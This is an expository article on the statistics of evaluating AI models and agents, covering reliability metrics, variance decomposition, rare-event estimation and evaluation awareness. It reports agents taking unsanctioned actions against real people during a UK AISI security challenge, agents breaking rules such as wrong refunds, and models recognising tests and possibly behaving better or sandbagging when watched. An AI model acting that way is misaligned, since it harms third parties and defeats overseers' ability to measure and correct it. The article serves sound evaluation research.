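| Safety | Severity of violations | 1 minus the average severity, from 0.25 for low to 1 for high |

Outcome consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. The three systems with an average success rate of 60 percent have outcome consistencies of 0.04, 0.40 and 1.

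Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer service requests. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Including the faulty tasks made the agents look less well calibrated, because an agent could be marked wrong when it was confident and correct.

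Their overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months and barely at all on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety so that a good average cannot hide a rare but serious violation.

Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Most coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but rewording the instructions lowered many models' success rates. Calibration had improved in recent models. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where a user still could not rely on an agent's confidence to identify its mistakes.

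Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts must score at least 0.64 because it reliably fails most tasks, while one that succeeds in half of its attempts can score as low as 0. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail more reliably.

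Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task should score 0. But its observed success rates over five runs will differ from 50 percent by chance, so its score will average 0.2.

### Whether long reasoning makes failures more erratic

Consistency measures do not distinguish an agent that always makes the same mistake from one that always succeeds. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at mistakes. They asked whether highly capable AI systems will fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave erratically.

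They divided a model's error into two parts, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. A value of 0 means that the model's errors are completely consistent, and a value of 1 means that they are all due to variation.

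Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is A. A researcher can write A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and measure error by squared distance. If a model always answers B, every answer equals its average answer, so its variance is 0. If it answers A and B equally often, its average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is equally far from A and B.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
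|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a measure of distance based on the probabilities that models gave to the options, but they found similar patterns with squared distance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On the science and general knowledge questions they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

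Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on every task. Questions that led to longer reasoning were also harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. Those with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Programming attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

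This does not prove that longer reasoning causes erratic errors, because a model may reason for longer in the attempts where its answer is already uncertain. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

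This share can rise without the model becoming more erratic overall. In the last table, the model that is right nine times in ten has the highest error-incoherence, but its variance is much smaller than the variance of the model that is right half the time. When a result is either right or wrong, error-incoherence on a single item equals the success rate p, because p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. Some of the rise with model size on hard questions may therefore reflect better performance. Better performance can't explain the rise with reasoning length, because models did worse on the questions that led to longer reasoning.

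The researchers also tried to reduce variance by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent can rarely use this method for its actions, since it cannot, for example, send a payment several times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge an important limitation, which is that their tasks had clear correct answers and they do not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong behaviour in any way that mattered for these tasks. If developers do reward the wrong behaviour, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models grow more capable.

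Another difficulty is that the method measures results, which can vary even when the agent's goal does not. Suppose an agent tries to hide its mistakes in every run but succeeds only half the time. An evaluator who records whether each mistake stayed hidden will see as much variation as in a series of coin tosses.

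## Rare behaviours and untested conditions

Repeated runs are a good way to measure outcomes that occur often enough to count. But some of the most important outcomes, such as an agent deleting a company's records, may never occur during a test. The evaluator then has to decide how much to infer from their absence.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a behaviour has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it never occurs in n trials is (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The upper limit is therefore the p for which

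(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the 95 percent upper limit is 3/300, or 1 percent.

The 95 percent describes how often the method works. If the true rate were above 1 percent, at least 95 of every 100 such 300-trial tests would include a case of the behaviour. The evaluator's credence that the rate is below 1 percent is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible at first, Laplace's rule of succession gives a credence of 1/302, or 0.33 percent, that the next trial after 300 clean ones will show the behaviour. An evaluator who knows that the developer trained the model to avoid the behaviour could reasonably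 treat lower rates as more plausible from the start and end with a lower figure.

If a behaviour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each use, a test of 1,000 trials will miss it about 90 percent of the time, but a million uses will produce about 100 cases.

| Trials in the test | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Upper limit after a clean test | Cases per million uses at that limit |
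|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The three million trials in the last row are impractical for most evaluations of agents. If each trial takes ten minutes, they would take 57 years of running time, although evaluators can run many at once.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

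Testing a model with a single reply to each request can miss harmful replies that appear when it is sampled many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy reply with 10,000 sampled replies to each of 313 harmful requests, using five models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74 percent and Qwen to 64 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

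These figures depend on the language model that judged the replies. If it mislabelled 1 in 50,000 harmless replies as harmful, 18 percent of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. False alarms could therefore explain the whole increase for Olmo. To explain the increase for Llama, the false-alarm rate would have to be nearly seven times as high.

Taking 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling needs fewer, because it draws replies from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. To make this version, Angell and colleagues averaged the model's activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model generated text.

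Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.1. The researchers sample from the unsafe version and count each appearance of the reply as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a case. In 500 samples the reply will appear about 50 times, which adds up to 0.05 of a case, so the estimated probability is 0.05/500 = 0.0001. If they took 500 samples from the original model instead, the reply would not appear at all 95 percent of the time.

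Angell and colleagues report that their method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They excluded requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful reply, so their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, remain unchecked. Estimates will usually be too low if the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never gives. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the group tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

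In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) present a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. It pauses generation at intervals and shifts computation towards the partial replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. For example, it might replace one risky partial reply with ten copies, each counting for a tenth as much, and let each copy continue differently. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on both small and large models.

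*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes research on rare events in these models as "still in its infancy". An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used models with only one to four layers. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a random input would make a model choose a particular token. The models used greedy decoding, so only the input was random. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

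One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimates for the bias the search introduced. Another method recorded the model's activations on n random inputs and split each record into two parts. It assumed the two parts were independent and combined every first part with every second part to make n² artificial records. The search methods estimated the token's probability more accurately.

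Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and got results less favourable to searching. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. The original comparison had used the true probabilities to adjust such estimates, but an evaluator would not have these in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more between tokens. It did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, except on one model, where it tied. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Both comparisons used the same tiny models, so they don't show how well the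 methods would work on a current chatbot.

### From tested requests to untested ones

An accurate risk estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the risk from a similar one. Angell and colleagues had one model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it was 19 percent for the most dangerous rewording.

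In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of requests to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce a rare behaviour. They estimate the probability that each test request produces the behaviour, then study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. Suppose 1 request in 100 has a probability above 10^−8, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent halves when the number of requests rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, 1 request in 10,000 will have a probability above 10^−2, and 1 in 100,000 will have a probability above 10^−1. The actual method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rank.

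This assumes that the line continues beyond the data and that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. It also depends heavily on ten results, which another test set might not reproduce.

The group tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes it tried, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were underestimates. The average error was a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten had an average error of at least a factor of 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny because the group usually measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted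 any reply with a key term, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues never forecast for a set of requests more than 1,000 times as large as the test set, and did not study what happens when users start sending different kinds of request. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the worst case among unseen requests, but their test was easier. They divided their reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test data and the data they were predicting.

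### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, a UK AISI evaluation produced a serious behaviour often enough to count. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a computer security challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 of them in a single run and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, which implies that the remaining nine of the 10 runs were of Mythos 5.

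The table gives 95 percent intervals from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, except that the upper limit for the five models with no cases comes from the rule of three. All the intervals treat the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
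| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5 to 14% |

The combined figure of 8 percent applies to this mixture of models. It would probably have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

The runs were not independent. AISI says the 19 actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours", and that some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten separate cases would. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 30 independent runs, the interval for all models would widen to about 3 to 23 percent. The share may also overestimate how often an agent working alone would act this way, because some agents might not have done so without the earlier agent's material.

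The interval also covers only this challenge and its settings. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The evaluation received this scrutiny because something had gone wrong, so it is a poor sample of AISI's evaluations in general. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. Running the same challenge 10,000 more times would give a much more precise rate for that challenge, but not a rate for other conditions.

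### Chance and changed conditions

Repeating a test with new seeds shows how a system's behaviour varies under the test's conditions, but it can't reveal behaviour that occurs only under other conditions. For example, an agent that deletes records only when it has an administrator's password will pass every trial of a test that never provides one, regardless of the seeds.

The rate in real use is an average over conditions, each weighted by how often it occurs:

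rate in use = (share of condition 1 × rate under condition 1) + (share of condition 2 × rate under condition 2) + …

If 2 percent of users give the agent the password, and it then deletes records 10 percent of the time, it will delete records in 0.2 percent of uses (0.02 × 0.10), or about 2,000 times in a million. But if a test runs a million trials without the password and finds no deletions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million. That limit applies only to use without the password, so it is far too low for real use.

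More knowledge can remove this kind of uncertainty. The hard part is knowing which condition to add to the tests, after which very few trials may be enough. In this example, 30 trials with the password would have a 96 percent chance of revealing the problem.

Wu and Hilton suggest drawing test inputs from a distribution so wide that every input the model might receive in use has at least a small probability. An untested condition would then become a rare one, and the evaluator could apply methods for rare events. But someone would have to specify that distribution. The evaluator would also need a strict definition of the harmful behaviour, because a model given very strange inputs might do almost anything by accident.

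### Models that can recognise a test

Not being tested is an especially hard condition for an evaluation to reproduce. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish evaluations from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better, deliberately perform worse to hide an ability, or break rules because it treats the consequences as unreal.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the interaction served a real need. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation record scored higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing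 would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models. Anthropic's trend is partly a comparison of sizes, since Haiku is its small model and Opus its large one.

Some of this success may come from how the group chose the records. Conversations without tools made up 76 percent of the evaluations but only 56 percent of the real uses. A model that used only this difference would score about 0.60, and all 12 models did much better. In one experiment, the identity of the model that wrote a record of real use also accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Models from every family rated records written by Claude models as more like real use.

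These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. A model's written reasoning provides some evidence of how often it considers the question. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in some tests for scheming. They treat such figures as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

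Evaluation awareness causes bias, an error that shifts results in the same direction however many trials the evaluator runs. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of real uses, but recognises 80 percent of tests and never breaks the rule in those. The evaluator will measure a rate of about 0.2 × 5, or 1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval will be roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent with 1,000 trials, and 0.94 to 1.06 percent with 100,000. The extra trials reduce random error, so the interval narrows around a figure that is only a fifth of the true rate.

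The evaluator cannot correct the result by multiplying it by five, because nobody knows the right factor, or even whether the result should be adjusted up or down. In the July incident, AISI could not establish how much the agents believed they were in a fictional test. If they believed it, they might have behaved better in a setting they took to be real.

To detect the bias, an evaluator has to change the model's assessment of its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the model's internal numbers associated with being in a test changed its safety-related behaviour. This method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator of a closed model can only change what the model reads, for example by making the test look more like ordinary work.

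## Separating and measuring the sources of variation

More trials reduce random error, but they cannot correct a bias such as the effect of evaluation awareness. A score can be too high because the evaluator happened to pick easy items, or because the system was lucky on ordinary ones. Repeating the same items reduces only the error from luck on those items.

### The two parts of a score's variance

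Suppose an evaluator picks n items at random from a large population of possible items and runs K independent trials of each. Let p be the system's success rate on an item, and let μ be the average of p over the whole population. The average result on one item differs from μ by

(average result − p) + (p − μ)

The first bracket is luck in the trials, and the second is how easy or hard the item is. To get the variance, we square this sum and average it over items and trials. The product of the two brackets drops out, because luck averages to zero on every item. A single trial has variance p(1 − p), and averaging K trials divides that by K. Averaging over n items then divides everything by n:

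Var(score) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

Var(p) is the variance of the success rates between items, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance within items. This split is known as the law of total variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies it to language model evaluations, and a lot of later work builds on that analysis. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance, and a 95 percent interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

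The system in the earlier example succeeds in 90 percent of trials on half the items and 30 percent on the rest. It averages 60 percent, and the variance between items, Var(p), is 0.09. Within items, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the easier half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the harder half, an average of 0.15. With 200 items and one trial each, the variance of the score is 0.09/200 + 0.15/200 = 0.0012, and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points.

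If the evaluator cares only about these particular 200 items, it doesn't matter whether they are typical, and the first term disappears.

| Trials per item | Standard error for the wider population | Standard error for these 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2.1 points | 0 |

Running ten trials on each of 200 items produces 2,000 results. Miller warns against treating them all as independent, which would give a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure for the wider population. An evaluator could actually achieve 1.1 points by running one trial on each of 2,000 different items.

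Separating the two parts of the variance requires at least two trials per item, and two are enough for a rough estimate. Two trials of an item with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of items with one success and one failure estimates the variance within items. In the example, two trials disagree on 30 percent of items, which gives an estimate of 0.15.

Many evaluators repeat the whole evaluation a few times and calculate the standard deviation of the scores, which wastes most of the information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers 100 items with a success rate of 50 percent and five trials each. The true standard deviation between runs is 5 points. The standard deviation of the five run scores will typically fall anywhere from 1.7 to 8.3 points, while averaging the variances within each item gives an estimate within about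 0.2 points of the true value. Averaging within items requires the random variation on one item to be independent of the variation on the others. This holds for sampling seeds but not for training seeds, which affect all the items at once.

### Uncertainty that more data do not remove

A system can be unpredictable even when the standard error is small. To see why, suppose we forecast the result of its next trial on a randomly chosen item and score the forecast by its squared error.

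| What the forecaster knows | Expected squared error | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The average, estimated from 200 items with one trial each | 0.2412 | More data, slightly |
| The average, estimated from 200 items with ten trials each | 0.2405 | More data, slightly |
| The exact average, 60 percent | 0.24 | Trials of the item in question |
| The exact rate on each item, 90 or 30 percent | 0.15 | The seed and a way to run the computation |
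| The complete starting state, with the means to replay it | 0 | Nothing left to reduce |

Estimation uncertainty accounts for only 0.0012 of the error in the first row, so running nine more trials of every item removes more than half of that amount but barely improves the forecast.

The drop from 0.24 to 0.15 comes from removing ignorance about the items, which any outside evaluator can do by repeating each item often enough. The remaining 0.15 is the average of p(1 − p), and no number of earlier trials will reduce it. As in the prime number example, it is irreducible for everyone except someone who can replay the exact computation, for whom it counts as ignorance.

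### Why a lower temperature does not help

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variance within items, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose every item in the example has a one-token answer with two candidates. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on the items with a 90 percent success rate and always fails on those with 30 percent, so the score falls from 60 percent to 50. Because the items' success rates are now 1 and 0, Var(p) rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the standard error for the wider population is still 3.5 points.

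Wang found the same kind of exchange in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variance in model comparisons was within items at temperature 0.8 and between items at temperature 0.2, but the total variance was about the same at both temperatures.

For questions that a model answers with its first token, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score instead of sampling an answer. This removes the variance within items without changing the temperature. It does not work when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning the model sampled.

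### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The two columns of standard errors for the 200 items measure uncertainty in two different quantities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls them benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

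According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, evaluators often publish a score without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the item results by √n. This is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example with one trial per item, it gives 3.5 points where 2.7 would be correct. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak.

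Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the specific items matter, for example when a company reruns the same 200 checks after every update. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Claims about a model's ability in mathematics or programming need generalized accuracy. Wang calls it incorrect to base confidence intervals only on variation between runs, as the developers of Terminal-Bench did. That criticism is fair if readers take the score as a measure of general ability, but such intervals are correct for performance on the fixed tasks.

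A weakness of generalized accuracy is that someone has to define the population. Miller's formulas assume that the items are random draws from an unseen "super-population". Benchmark authors usually collect the items they can find and discard those that seem too easy, so the items may represent a population that no user encounters. NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, found the chemistry questions particularly hard for the models it tested. A population with more chemistry questions would give lower scores, and the standard error does not account for this dependence on the choice of population.

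### Small benchmarks and related items

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested the rule on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer items they did so less often.

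The rule fails completely when a system gets everything right. If it succeeds on 20 items out of 20, the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. Wilson's method gives 84 to 100 percent. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally plausible gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for single scores.

Both methods assume independent results with one success rate, so an evaluator can't simply apply them to ten trials of every item. The simulations favoured the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same distribution that the analysis assumed. With other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the bell-curve method.

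A different problem with larger benchmarks is that their items are often related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller calculated an Anthropic model's standard error on DROP as 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when including the covariance between results on the same passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same adjustment raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

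Survey statisticians use a formula to plan for such groups. If m items share each source, and results from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with unrelated items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests how well this formula predicts real results on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from each template. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

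In a pilot on other questions, ρ was 0.74, so the formula predicts an increase by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. The measured increase on the remaining questions was 3.5. Most of the discrepancy arose because the pool of templates was small. Each draw of 100 different templates used up much of the pool, so the draws varied unusually little. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction came within 1 percent of the measured value.

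Miller's correction fails when the tasks come from very few sources. SWE-bench Verified takes its programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu built intervals for samples of 40 tasks by resampling whole projects, which works much like Miller's method. With tasks from two projects, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 53 percent of the time, and with one project they never did, because a single project contains no information about how much projects differ. Qiu used other systems' published results to supply that information, which raised coverage to about 95 percent. The same remedy did not fully correct the intervals on GSM-Symbolic when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

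### Comparing two systems on the same items

Most evaluations compare systems, and then the choice of items matters less, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one system's result from the other's on each item before averaging. For systems A and B with K trials each, the variance of the difference is

Var(p_A − p_B)/n + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)])/(nK)

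Suppose system B succeeds in 95 percent of trials on the easier items in the example and 35 percent on the harder ones, which makes it 5 points better than system A on every item. The first term is then zero, however much the items differ in difficulty.

| Standard error of the difference, 200 items | 1 trial each | 10 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Different random items for each system | 4.8 points | 3.2 points |
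| Same items, paired | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

Pairing or repetition alone leaves a 5-point advantage within the range of chance. Together they make it obvious.

No real pair of systems differs by the same amount on every item, so the usual size of the first term matters. Wang measured both terms for more than 100,000 pairs of models, calling the first data noise and the second prediction noise, and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging over repeated trials can therefore make comparisons much more sensitive. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50 percent would have to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test in an unpaired comparison with single trials. Pairing reduces this to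 8 points, and pairing with enough repeated trials reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also found that in paired comparisons with one trial per item, the standard error of the difference is usually close to √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is one model's average success rate. For system A this gives 3.5 points, near the true 3.8.

These regularities probably depend on the models being alike. Wang suggests that current models find the same items hard because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. A system built on different principles might fail on different items, and pairing would then help less. Wang's measurements also don't account for related items and cover only tests of correctness, so they provide little evidence about, for example, how often agents break safety rules.

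### Mixed and hierarchical models

Forecasting individual items requires estimating each item's success rate, which takes many trials. With one trial per item, the obvious forecast is that the next trial will have the same result. In the two-level example, this forecast has an expected squared error of 0.30, which is worse than forecasting 60 percent for every item.

Forecasts improve when each item's estimate moves part of the way towards the group average, a method statisticians call partial pooling. The system succeeds three times as often on easier items as on harder ones (0.9 against 0.3), so an item on which it has succeeded once is an easier one with probability 0.75. The best forecast for that item's next trial is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. After a failure, the best forecast is 0.375, by the same reasoning. These forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.21.

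The calculation used the fact that there are two kinds of item, which an evaluator would not know. A hierarchical model instead estimates from the data how much items differ, and pools their results accordingly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents UK AISI software that does this at several levels, with trials grouped within items, items within subject areas, and subject areas within models. The software is designed partly for agent evaluations that are too expensive to produce even 20 results.

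A Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values with their probabilities, which is useful when a safety policy sets a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25 percent on a test of a dangerous ability, and ask whether a score of 24.9 percent is harmless and 25.1 percent risky. If a model succeeds on 14 of 50 independent items, its score of 28 percent is above the threshold. Assuming all rates were equally plausible before the test, the probability that its true success rate is above 25 percent is about 72 percent. The policy can then set the probability that should trigger a response.

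Partial pooling requires more decisions from the evaluator, who has to choose the starting assumptions and check that the fitting procedure has converged. It can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. If a model behaves dangerously on one item but well on a hundred similar ones, and the evaluator has run few trials, the estimate for the dangerous item will move towards the harmless average.

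Keller and colleagues used a related tool, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version,

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Using the log-odds keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever value the right side takes. A system with an ability of 0.4 succeeds about 60 percent of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 35 percent on an item of difficulty 1. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates them from all the systems together, so results from one system help show how hard the items are for another.

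The group fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The mixed models also separated variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, but the tasks differed in their sources of variation, which the averages alone would not show. Results on word problems about small tables varied more from question to question, and less across repeated attempts, than results on judging whether arguments are logically valid.

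NIST claims narrower intervals only for mixed models that fit the data, and a model can fail to fit in several ways. In the two-level example, the item difficulties form two clusters, which a bell curve cannot match. The simple version of the model assumes that an item that is hard for one system is hard for every other, which may be false. Results may also be less independent than they seem. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, many of them modified copies of a small number of original models. Counting such copies as separate evidence makes estimates look more precise than they are. The paper also found that some items remained correlated after accounting for the models' underlying abilities, which breaks another common assumption.

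### Prompts and judges

All the formulas so far treat the wording of the instructions and the marking method as fixed. If another reasonable wording would have shifted the whole score, the standard error leaves out that variation, and testing more items will not correct the omission. Suppose the choice of wording moves a system's average score with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator who uses one wording and 20,000 items will calculate a standard error of about 0.35 points. The standard error is actually about 2.0 points if the score is used to estimate the average over all reasonable wordings, so the evaluator's 95 percent interval will contain that average only about a quarter of the time.

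*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the sources of variation in one experiment where three language models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Each model judged every reply eight times under each combination of five versions of its instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgements. Disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for 44 percent of the variation, the largest share. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5 percent.

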